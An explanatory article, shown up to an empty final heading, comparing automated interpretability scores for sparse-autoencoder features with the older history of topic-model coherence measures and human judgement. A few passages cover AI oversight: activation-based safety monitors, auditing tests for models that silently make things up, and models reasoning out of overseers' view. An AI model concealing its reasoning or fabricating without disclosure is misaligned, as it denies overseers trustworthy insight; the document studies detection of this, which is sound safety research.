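# When automated interpretability scores diverge from human understanding of learned features

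## Topics, features and three things that can be measured

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain what the parts of a neural network respond to, and then to score those explanations. An explanation is a short text, often a single phrase. Readers tend to take a high score as a sign that a person could understand that part of the network, but whether they are right is an empirical question. The same problem arose in 2009 in topic modelling, an older branch of text analysis. In both fields an algorithm finds patterns without human labels, and somebody then has to decide whether the patterns mean anything.

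### Topic models

A topic model is a statistical model that describes each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, each topic being a probability distribution over words. It takes in the documents, usually reduced to counts of which words occur where, and a number of topics that the researcher picks. Two tables come out. One holds the probability $\beta_{k,w}$ of each word $w$ under each topic $k$. The other holds $\theta_{d,k}$, the share of topic $k$ in document $d$. Together they give the probability of meeting a word in a document:

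$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{d,k}\,\beta_{k,w}$$

Fitting the model means finding tables that make the observed words probable. The most influential version, latent Dirichlet allocation, dates from 2003.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, fitted such a model with fifty topics to English Wikipedia articles. One topic had the top words *station, line, bridge, railway, trains*. Most readers would label it "railways", but the model itself outputs only words and probabilities. It describes each article as a mixture of topics, so an article about a new railway bridge might be 60% this topic and 40% topics about construction and local government (these figures are invented). Political scientists, literary scholars and biologists use topic models to find themes in collections too large to read. A topic that nobody can name is of little use to them,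 even if it helps the model predict words.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers at every layer. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given token. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages where its activation is high and look for what they have in common.

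The inputs that activate a neuron often seem to have nothing in common. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a particular pattern across many neurons) instead of its own neuron. Few concepts are present at once, so the patterns can overlap without interfering much. If this is how networks work, single neurons are the wrong unit to study.

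A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of $n$ activations for one token. An encoder turns it into a longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of $m$ numbers, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original:

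$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU simply replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $m$ units is a feature, which some papers call a latent, and the whole set of features that one SAE has learned is its dictionary. A feature has two halves: the encoder's weights fix when it is active, and a column of the decoder's weights is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

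$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |z_j|$$

The squared error is zero only when the rebuilt activations equal the real ones. If it were the whole loss, nothing in training would keep most units inactive, and an SAE with more units than inputs could copy its input by using many units at once. The other term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of all the feature activations. Minimizing it pushes most of them to exactly zero, and without the squared error all of them would go to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active features directly.

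For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues turned 2,304 activations per token into a dictionary of 73,728 features, and tried settings with 80 to 320 features active at a time. Early SAEs on small models produced features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and results like these made the method popular. However, the loss does not refer to concepts. Researchers hope that the most economical way to rebuild the activations also matches the network's own concepts, but a low loss does not establish this hypothesis.

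Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an essay presented as a working hypothesis that superposition was a misreading of early evidence, and that weak tools and flawed architectures made neurons look more tangled than they were. A 2023 project that Cammarata began at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) have one main job. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the models and criteria differ. Such counts also depend on the tool used to judge the neurons. In the audits, a neuron for the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the text before each token, and so missed that the neuron was often active just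 before the word "boat".

### Fit, automated scores and understanding

Claims that one topic model or one SAE is "better" than another can be based on any of three quantities, and switching between them causes much confusion.

Statistical fit is how well a model accounts for its data. For a topic model the usual measure is held-out likelihood, the probability that the model gives to text it was not trained on. Researchers often report it as perplexity, the same quantity rescaled so that lower is better: for $N$ held-out words,

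$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{N}\log p(\text{held-out words})\right)$$

Perplexity and reconstruction error both measure fit without human judgement. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model is on average as uncertain about a word as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely words. For an SAE, fit is the reconstruction error, which papers commonly convert into explained variance, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

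Automated scores can also stand in for human judgement. Topic modelling uses coherence measures, which score a topic by how often its top words occur together in a reference collection of texts. Work on neurons and features uses explanation scores, which measure how well a language model can use an explanation to predict where the neuron or feature is active. These scores are as easy to produce as perplexity and look much like it in a results table, but a coherence score, unlike perplexity, matters only as an estimate of what people would say about the topic if asked.

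The remaining quantity is human understanding, meaning what people would say or could do. It is the hardest to define. Hoyle and colleagues decline to formalise coherence and describe it as "an intangible sense, available to human readers", that a set of words belongs to one identifiable category. Experimenters have had to devise tasks to measure that sense. In word intrusion, people look for the one word that does not belong among a topic's top words. Rating is more direct: people see the topic and score its quality, conventionally on a three-point scale. Other researchers ask people to write a label, because they consider a topic interpretable if different readers would name it alike. With neurons and features, a person can read an explanation and predict which words will produce a high activation. A more demanding task is to predict the effect of a change, such as whether the model will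 begin to write about trains if a researcher forces a "railways" feature on.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Someone who knows no Finnish can often pick out the one English word in a list of Finnish words without knowing what the list is about. Likewise, a person might predict without error that a feature is active on the word "bridge" without knowing what the network then does with that feature. So a statement that a score "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

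The main reason not to measure human understanding every time is the number of features. Suppose a reader needs one minute per feature and earns 15 dollars an hour, the rate Hoyle and colleagues paid their crowdworkers. One reader would take about 1,230 hours to go through the 73,728 features of the Gemma dictionary once, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars. Korznikov and colleagues compared three SAE designs at five levels of sparsity on the same layer, which comes to more than a million features and about nine years of full-time reading with one reader per feature. A single dictionary for a larger model can contain millions of features. Topic models have only fifty to a few hundred topics, but even there developers moved to automated measures, because human experiments are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a model.

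### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory, help in judging a stand-in. Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter. Validity, in the definition Hoyle and colleagues use, is the extent to which a measurement measures what it is intended to measure in the real world.

Suppose a researcher measures how much people read by counting the books on their shelves. Two assistants who count the same shelves will get the same number, so the measure is reliable. But it may not be valid, because some people borrow their books and others buy books they never open. Asking people on a random day how many hours they read that week might be more valid but still unreliable, because the answer changes from week to week.

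The shelf count may also have been a good measure of reading once. In a town where everyone bought their books and read them, a study would have found a strong correlation between the two. That correlation doesn't show that the count would work in a town with a good library. A measure is validated only for the cases on which someone has checked it, and applying it to new cases requires a new assumption. The correlation would also probably not last if the town offered a prize for the fullest shelves.

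Whether a score is reliable enough depends on its use. A score that is noisy for single features can still have a steady average over ten thousand of them. That average may be good enough to compare two dictionaries, even if the individual scores are useless for deciding whether to believe a particular explanation.

### Descriptions of activations in use in 2026

SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them in June as a valuable tool. But someone still has to interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it, and searching a fixed collection can find only the texts in it. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write activating texts instead. Its texts activated 89% of SAE features that were not used in its training. Anyone can check such a text by running the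 original model on it.

Another approach turns activations directly into prose, without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training again rewards reconstruction, so the target is still statistical fit. The researchers note that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or even related to what the activation represents. They kept it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift.

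Researchers have used the descriptions to find real faults. When an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This helped the researchers find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The team also tested whether a description was related to what the model would do next. While Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description indicated that it planned to rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

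Some of the descriptions are false. They can attribute phrases to a text that never contained them. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends looking for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims, and confirming findings by other methods. In May the method also required too much compute for large-scale monitoring, because it generated hundreds of tokens for every activation.

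Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that by December Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is also moving away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms and towards safety work that should bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers have less to read and activations matter more.

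Longer training does not always make the descriptions more useful for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests around auditing tasks, such as detecting that a hint had misled a model or that a model had made something up without saying so. Results on every test improved early in training, but extended training then worsened results on some of the auditing tests.

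## The 2009 experiment in which better fit went with less coherent topics

Before 2009, researchers mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood or by performance on an outside task such as information retrieval. Papers usually printed a few topics to show that they were meaningful and left readers to judge. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured the likelihood of several topic models, then paid online workers to judge the topics. The model that predicted unseen text best on most counts produced the topics that did worst in the workers' judgements.

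### Models, texts and workers

The experiment compared three models that differ in what they assume about how topics mix. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest, makes no assumption and fits each document's topic shares as free parameters, so the number of parameters grows with the collection. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the shares as random draws from a distribution in which the topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows topics to be correlated. If articles about elections also tend to be about legislation, CTM can learn the connection, which should help it predict words.

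The team fitted each model separately to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics, for eighteen fitted models in total. They removed proper nouns because workers in early trials had needed too much general knowledge to succeed. They held back a fifth of the documents to measure likelihood.

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each job had ten questions, paid between 7 and 15 cents, and was done by eight people. To make the work more engaging, the team showed workers the "correct" answer after they gave their own, presented as if it were another user's choice. In small trials this had not biased the answers.

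### Word intrusion

Word intrusion tests whether a topic's words belong together. The experimenter picks a topic at random and takes its five most probable words. To these the experimenter adds an intruder, a word with low probability in this topic but high probability in some other one. The low probability makes it unlikely that the intruder fits the topic by accident, and the high probability elsewhere stops people from rejecting it just because it is rare. The worker sees the six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow* nearly everyone picks "apple". In *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* people can only guess. (Researchers later adapted the test to SAE features, with texts in place of words.)

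The score is called model precision. For topic $k$ of model $m$, let $\omega^m_k$ be the true intruder, $i^m_{k,s}$ the word that worker $s$ picked, and $S$ the number of workers:

$$\mathrm{MP}^m_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i^m_{k,s} = \omega^m_k\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two words are the same and 0 otherwise, so model precision is the share of workers who found the intruder. Someone who guesses will be right one time in six.

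One topic from the 50-topic LDA model of the *Times* had the top words *committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis*. Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. At most one worker can have found the real intruder, so the topic's precision was at most 1/8, lower than the average from guessing. The topic *artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting*, from the same model, scored high.

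The seven workers were clearly not guessing. They presumably saw a good topic about lawmaking with one stray word in it. Six unrelated words could produce the same model precision, with the answers scattered across the list. Model precision does not distinguish these cases, even though a reader could label only the lawmaking topic.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found more cases like this when they asked people to rate the topics from the 2009 data directly. Raters gave a business topic containing the word "loch" 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, because one odd word did not bother them, but its intrusion score was only 0.25 because workers picked "loch". Sometimes the random intruder happened to fit, as "village" did among *census, ethnic, female, male, population*. The test can also overrate a topic. The list *choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist* got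 a perfect intrusion score but only 0.14 from raters, because an intruder can stand out even from words that have little to do with each other. Morstatter and Liu (2018), in *In Search of Coherence and Consensus*, reproduced model precision on scientific abstracts and news with eight workers per question, and proposed a variant of the test to measure how closely a topic's words relate to one another.

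Some sensible topics fail the word intrusion test because their words belong together only in a certain kind of document. When Hoyle and colleagues repeated the test on the *Times*, only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic whose words included *bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen* and *broker*. These words are typical of the newspaper's property listings. The result so depends on who takes the test, and *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) criticises the test for assuming that there is one neutral perspective on coherence.

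The choice of intruder matters as well. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) gave the test to philosophy students, using topics from philosophy of science journals. They matched each intruder to the topic's words in frequency, so that nobody could spot it by how common it was. They concluded that in specialist texts experimenters also need to consider how close the intruder is in meaning to the topic.

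### Topic intrusion

A coherent list of words is of limited use if the model assigns it to the wrong documents. Topic intrusion tests whether readers agree with the model about what a document contains. The worker sees the title and first 500 characters of a document, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in the document, according to the model. The fourth, the intruder, is a random choice from the topics with low shares. The worker picks the topic that doesn't belong.

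Here the team wanted a score that takes account of how wrong an answer is. Rejecting a topic that makes up half the document, according to the model, is a bigger disagreement than rejecting one that makes up a twentieth. Let $\hat\theta^m_{d,*}$ be the share of the true intruder in document $d$, and $\hat\theta^m_{d,s}$ the share of the topic that worker $s$ picked. The topic log odds are

$$\mathrm{TLO}^m_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta^m_{d,*} - \log \hat\theta^m_{d,s}\right)$$

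In the slides for their conference talk, Chang and colleagues give an example in which the intruder topic has a share of 0.05. A worker who finds it contributes log(0.05/0.05) = 0, the best possible value. Picking a topic with a share of 0.15 instead contributes −1.1, and picking one with a share of 0.5 contributes −2.3. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored near the top, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored near the bottom.

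Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017) showed a flaw in this score in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*. They built a model to give every document nearly equal shares of all 100 topics. The ratio of two nearly equal shares is close to 1, so its logarithm is close to 0 whichever topic the worker picks. With shares of 0.0095 and 0.0105, for instance, a wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.1. On Associated Press news, this model scored better than LDA (−0.12 against −0.78), although workers found the intruder only 39% of the time for this model and 84% of the time for LDA. The topic log odds from 2009 therefore depend partly on how evenly each model spreads its shares.

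### What the workers found

The table gives two measures of fit from the 2009 experiment. The left-hand number in each cell is the average log likelihood of a held-out word, where closer to zero is better. The right-hand number is the predictive rank. For each document, the team sorted the whole vocabulary by the model's predicted probabilities and averaged the positions of the words that occurred there, so lower is better. Bold marks the best value in each row.

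| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | **−7.3214** / **784** | −7.3335 / 789 | −7.3384 / 796 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.2761 / 778 | **−7.2647** / **762** | −7.2834 / 785 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.2477 / 777 | −7.2467 / **756** | **−7.2382** / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | **−7.5257** / 962 | −7.5332 / **937** | −7.5378 / 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4629 / 936 | **−7.4385** / **880** | −7.4748 / 952 |
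| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4266 / 930 | **−7.3872** / **852** | −7.4355 / 945 |

CTM had the best predictive rank in five of the six settings, but the best likelihood in only three. In most settings, workers found the intruding word least often in CTM's topics and most often in LDA's. LDA and pLSI also generally beat CTM on topic intrusion. Average precision ran from roughly 0.65 to 0.80, far above the one in six expected from guessing, so most of CTM's topics still made sense to people, even though they were less coherent than the others.

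Chang and colleagues also plotted the human scores against likelihood and drew a regression line for each model on each collection. The lines for model precision slope down, meaning that people found fewer intruders as likelihood rose. The evidence from topic intrusion is weaker, because the topic log odds hardly changed with the number of topics for LDA and pLSI, and fell with rising likelihood only for CTM.

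### How far the result reaches

Each of those lines is based on three points, one for each number of topics. Likelihood rose with the number of topics in every case, so the lines cannot separate the effect of better fit from that of more topics. They would look the same if fit had no effect on coherence and people disliked models with many topics.

Comparing different models with the same number of topics avoids this problem, but the differences in fit are then small. Converted to perplexity, the gap between the best and worst models is under 2% in four of the six settings and never more than 5%. With 50 topics, LDA had a better likelihood than CTM on both collections, which agrees with the general human preference for LDA. With 150 topics on the *Times*, CTM's lead over LDA in likelihood was 0.001. Hoyle and colleagues also later calculated that eight judges were too few to detect differences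 between models reliably.

Lau and colleagues checked how consistent the human judgements were. They collected about twelve more intrusion judgements per topic for 600 of the topics, following the original procedure, and randomly split each topic's judges into two groups. The two groups' precision scores correlated at 0.74 for Wikipedia and 0.77 for the *Times*, which is decent but far from perfect agreement for a single topic. A fitted model's average intrusion score correlated at about 0.9 with the average rating that other people gave its topics, compared with about 0.65 for individual topics. So people's ranking of the models in 2009 was probably not an artifact of the intrusion task.

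Bhatia and colleagues ran topic intrusion on new texts, with 100 topics per model, and scored each model by the share of workers who found the intruder. CTM again did worse than LDA on Associated Press news, 64% to 84%, but both scored 66% on the British National Corpus, a mixture of books, journals, letters and pamphlets.

In a much larger comparison, *Topic Modeling for Interpretable Text Classification From EHRs* found no correlation between an automated interpretability score and how well 3,210 topic models classified electronic health records. It used an automated score because there were far too many models for human judges. The comparison is not a replication of the 2009 experiment, because it measured classification rather than likelihood and its result is only as good as the automated score. But it suggests that the downward slope is not a general law.

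The 2009 experiment showed that better fit does not guarantee meaningful topics. Researchers had been choosing models by likelihood and presenting the topics as meaningful, as if it did. The experiment covered too few models to show that improving a topic model's fit will usually make its topics worse.

### Why fit and coherence parted

Chang and colleagues offered several explanations, most of them tentatively. One is that because CTM looks for topics that go together, the intruder for one topic may come from a closely related topic and so be hard to spot. If so, the low scores are partly due to the test. The "village" example shows that this happens, but it probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because Lau and colleagues removed the intruders before asking for ratings. If badly chosen intruders had been the only problem, CTM's topics should have been rated well, and the two measures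 would probably not have agreed so closely about which models were better.

Another explanation is that models with more topics make finer distinctions, which are less useful to people. A model with 150 topics can divide politics into several similar topics, each with its own typical word frequencies. That helps to predict the words of an article, but a reader who sees five words from each topic may not see how they differ. With more topics, there are also more similar ones that an intruder can come from, so some of this effect may again be due to the test.

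The team suggested that pLSI's precision fell as the number of topics grew because the model was overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in its training documents. But overfitting normally worsens predictions on new text, and the table shows that pLSI's held-out likelihood improved at every step from 50 to 150 topics. Words with several meanings may also have lowered precision. Topics whose words have many senses in WordNet, a dictionary database, tended to have lower precision, but the correlation was weak (−0.235).

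The most general explanation is that likelihood depends only on the probabilities a model gives to words, and very different topics can produce the same probabilities. Suppose one model has an art topic (*painting* 50%, *gallery* 30%, *museum* 20%) and a tax topic (*tax* 50%, *budget* 30%, *deficit* 20%). In this model, one article about museum funding is 60% art and 40% tax, and another is 40% art and 60% tax. A second model has two blended topics instead, each accounting for the whole of one article. The topic for the 60/40 article starts with *painting* 30%, *tax* 20%, *gallery* 18%, and the other topic is the reverse blend. The first model also gives "painting" a probability of 30% in the 60/40 article (0.6 × 0.5), and the two models agree in the same way on every other word in both articles. No measure based on these probabilities can distinguish the models, even though a reader could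 name the topics only in the first.

This explains how likelihood can fail to track coherence, but not why the two should move in opposite directions. That would require something that improves prediction while making the topics less coherent. The best candidate in the 2009 data is the growing number of topics.

### A program in place of the judges

Chang and colleagues advised developers to evaluate topic models by how well they perform in real tasks instead of optimising likelihood. They also raised the "intriguing possibility" of building models that directly optimise the new measures of human judgement, either by feeding people's answers into training or by creating "a computational proxy that simulates human judgments". They meant the proxy to be a training target as well as a measure. The field adopted such a proxy, the coherence measure NPMI.

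## Automated coherence scores and their failure to carry over to neural topic models

Coherence measures began to replace held-out likelihood soon after the 2009 experiment. In tests on the topic models of the time, their scores agreed well with human judgments. Developers then used the same measures to compare neural topic models, whose topics often look quite different, but nobody checked until 2021 whether the scores still agreed with human judgments.

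### From ratings to word counts

All the common coherence measures are based on the assumption that words on the same theme tend to occur near each other. Most use a topic's top ten words and count two words as co-occurring when both appear within a fixed-length window that slides along the reference texts.

In 2010 David Newman and colleagues asked people to rate topics on a three-point scale and tried several ways of predicting the ratings. The most consistent was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

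$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of windows that contain the word $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both words. A topic's score is the sum or average of the scores for all pairs of its top words. Lau and colleagues recount that scores based on Wikipedia counts agreed with the raters almost as closely as the raters agreed with one another.

A year later David Mimno and colleagues scored topics by the log conditional probability of one word given another, $\log\,[P(a,b)/P(b)]$. They took the counts from the modelled documents, so they needed no outside collection. Their scores also correlated well with expert ratings. On newer topics, Hoyle and colleagues found that both measures, in their original form, had only low correlations with human judgement.

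PMI is biased towards rare words. In the data that Lau and colleagues collected, people gave the same perfect rating to *cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor* and to *city, county, district, population, town*. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the PMI scores were 0.61 and 0.34. The word "city" was about twenty times as common as "cell" in the reference collection. To reduce the bias, the team divided PMI by the largest value it could take for a pair that occurs together that often:

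$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

Normalized PMI (NPMI) rescales PMI so that it is −1 for words that never occur together, 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that occur only together. The two topics scored 0.59 and 0.52 on NPMI, much closer to the human judgment.

### Why rare words that travel together score high

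Take two fairly common words that each occur in 1% of windows and occur together in 0.1%. By chance they would meet in only 0.01% of windows, so they meet ten times as often as expected:

$$\frac{\log\,(0.001/0.0001)}{-\log 0.001}=\frac{2.30}{6.91}\approx 0.33$$

Now take two rare words that each occur in 0.01% of windows and occur together in 0.008%. They meet 8,000 times as often as expected:

$$\frac{\log\,(0.00008/0.00000001)}{-\log 0.00008}=\frac{8.99}{9.43}\approx 0.95$$

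The second pair is rarer, but its words are also more strongly associated. Of the windows that contain one word, 80% also contain the other, compared with 10% for the common pair. The table separates the effect of rarity from the effect of association.

| | Together in 10% of their windows | Together in 80% of their windows |
|---|---|---|
| Each word in 1% of all windows | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Each word in 0.01% of all windows | 0.60 | 0.95 |

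Rarity alone nearly doubles the score in the left-hand column, so normalizing reduces PMI's bias toward rare words without removing it. The score rises more when words usually appear together, as common words seldom do. "City" occurs in all sorts of sentences without "mayor", while a technical term like "basidia" (the spore-bearing cells of some fungi) rarely appears without other words about fungi nearby. So a list of technical terms can easily outscore a list of ordinary words that any reader would recognise as a theme.

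The main alternative to NPMI is $C_v$, which came out of a systematic comparison of coherence measures by Michael Röder and colleagues in 2015. According to Prouteau and colleagues, the program lists each top word's NPMI with all the top words, using a wide window of about 110 words. It adds up these lists to get a profile of the whole topic, measures how similar each word's list is to that profile, and averages the results. Two words can therefore count as related because they appear with similar words, even if they rarely appear together.

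### What the 2014 test covered

NPMI's reputation rests mostly on the 2014 study by Lau and colleagues. They compared NPMI scores with their human ratings of the 2009 topics, using about eight ratings per topic. When they averaged the scores of all the topics in each fitted model, NPMI correlated with the human ratings at 0.90 for the Wikipedia models and 0.98 for the *New York Times* models. The correlation for plain PMI was only 0.49 on Wikipedia.

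For single topics, the NPMI correlations were lower, at 0.64 and 0.74. But one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at only 0.62 and 0.63, so NPMI predicted the average opinion about as well as an individual rater did. The team also trained a program to do the word intrusion test using similar word counts. Its results correlated with the human results at above 0.9 for whole models and about 0.6 for single topics.

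These good results gave developers in 2014 reason to trust NPMI. However, each whole-model correlation rests on only nine fitted models, and all the models were of the three types from 2009. Both collections were general, and the reference texts came from the same sources as the modelled texts. The study could not show how NPMI would behave on other kinds of model or text.

### Forty papers without human judges

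Neural topic models are topic models fit with neural networks. Many use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Hoyle and colleagues point out that embeddings are closely related to NPMI, because common methods for learning them in effect compress a table of PMI values. A model with access to embeddings might therefore produce topics that have high NPMI but do little to help a reader understand the documents.

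In their Wikipedia examples, a classical LDA model produced a hurricane topic with the top words *tropical, storm, hurricane, cyclone, depression* and an NPMI of 0.39. The neural model's version, *tropical, landfall, cyclone, utc, weakening*, scored 0.45, although most readers would probably find it harder to name. Another neural topic, *spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae*, scored 0.46. The average NPMI over all topics was 0.16 for the classical model and 0.26 for the neural one.

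Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers from a survey of the field to find out how developers evaluated neural topic models. Each paper introduced a new model and claimed that its topics were more coherent than those of an existing model. None included a systematic human evaluation.

The automated scores were also hard to compare across papers. Of the 36 papers with a coherence score, 26 used NPMI, but only ten stated which reference collection the counts came from. Several counted words as co-occurring if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a setting nobody had compared with human judgement. Six cited the 2014 study and its code, which left the collection unclear because the study recommends texts from the same source as the modelled ones, while the code uses Wikipedia by default. Only five papers tuned the settings of all the models they compared. So the scores would have been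 an unreliable guide to progress even if NPMI had been a perfectly valid measure.

### The missing comparison with people

Hoyle and colleagues then compared a classical model, LDA in the popular Mallet implementation, with two neural models themselves. The Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE) resembles LDA in structure but is fitted with a neural network. The Embedded Topic Model (ETM) builds word embeddings into its topics. For each model, the team tried 164 combinations of settings, discarded results with very repetitive topics, and kept the version with the highest NPMI, much as a developer would. This produced fifty topics per model on Wikipedia and fifty on the *Times*, or 300 in total.

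They also worked out in advance that detecting a difference of four coherent topics out of fifty would require 15 judges per topic for ratings and 25 for word intrusion, compared with the eight used in 2009.

D-VAE had by far the highest NPMI, with LDA second. Human judgments showed a much less clear difference between the models. D-VAE also did best on word intrusion, but LDA did best on ratings, and the averages were close on both tasks. Average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 on the three-point scale, and people found between 70% and 80% of the intruders.

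Across individual topics, NPMI and $C_v$ correlated with human judgement at roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the task and the reference collection. With reference texts from the same source as the modelled texts, NPMI correlated with ratings at 0.41 for Wikipedia and 0.37 for the *Times*, down from 0.64 and 0.74 in 2014. The 2021 study used a rank correlation and the 2014 study did not, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, because Lau and colleagues expected rank correlations to be higher on this task. The correlation for Wikipedia also fell from 0.41 to 0.21 when people rated on a five-point scale.

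The neural models may not account for the whole drop. The correlations pool one classical model with two neural ones, the raters came from a different website, and the team had joined names such as "New York City" into single words. Choosing every model for its high NPMI may also have weakened the correlations. Some evidence does link the drop to D-VAE, which produced six of the eight topics that Hoyle and colleagues list as the largest disagreements between NPMI and human judgments.

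A developer mostly wants to know whether a higher average score means a better model. To test this, the team repeatedly drew two random sets of fifty topics from the 150 for a collection and treated them as the output of two models. They then calculated what share of the significant differences found by a measure were between sets with equivalent human scores. The lowest share was 19%, for $C_v$ checked against ratings. For NPMI it was never below 31%. NPMI also missed real differences, since people's scores differed in about half or more of the cases where it showed none.

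This failure differs from the one in 2009, when the models that predicted text best tended to have less coherent topics. In 2021, all of NPMI's correlations with human judgement were still positive and statistically significant, but the differences in NPMI between models did not match the size of the differences in human judgement. Some neural models also have much higher NPMI than anything in the 2014 data, and no one had shown that people notice further increases at that level.

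### Whether the human test was at fault

The disagreements in the 2021 data follow a pattern. For each of five topics, the table shows some of the top words, the NPMI, the average rating on a scale of 1 to 3, and the share of people who found the intruder.

| Top words | Model | NPMI | Rating | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | D-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, deepest, esteemed | D-VAE | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
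| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers, amidships | D-VAE | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, patients | D-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, county, governor | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The abbreviations in the top row come from company earnings reports, where they nearly always occur together. Words like "city" and "governor" are obviously related, but they may not often occur within ten words of each other. As expected from the arithmetic above, the measure is sensitive to fixed phrases and specialist vocabulary.

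The survey also asked people whether they knew the words. For LDA and ETM, more than 90% of answers came from people who said they knew them, compared with only about 70% for D-VAE. Topics with higher NPMI or $C_v$ tended to have less familiar words (a correlation of −0.29).

Defenders of NPMI can therefore reasonably reply that the human test was partly at fault if the crowdworkers were the wrong judges. People who use topic models usually know their subject. A mycologist would have no trouble with *spore, basidia, hyphae*, and a low rating from someone who has never seen these words is weak evidence of the topic's quality. In the data, people who knew the words gave this topic an average rating of 2.6, and those who didn't gave it 2.1.

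Hoyle and colleagues checked this by removing the answers of people who said they didn't know the words, though saying one knows a word is a weak substitute for expertise. D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, and most correlations rose too. With Wikipedia as the reference collection, NPMI now correlated with ratings at 0.59 for the *Times* topics and 0.51 for the Wikipedia topics. The reply therefore explains part of the gap. Even so, at least one in six of the differences between sets of topics in the automated scores did not appear in the human scores.

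### Experts and real tasks

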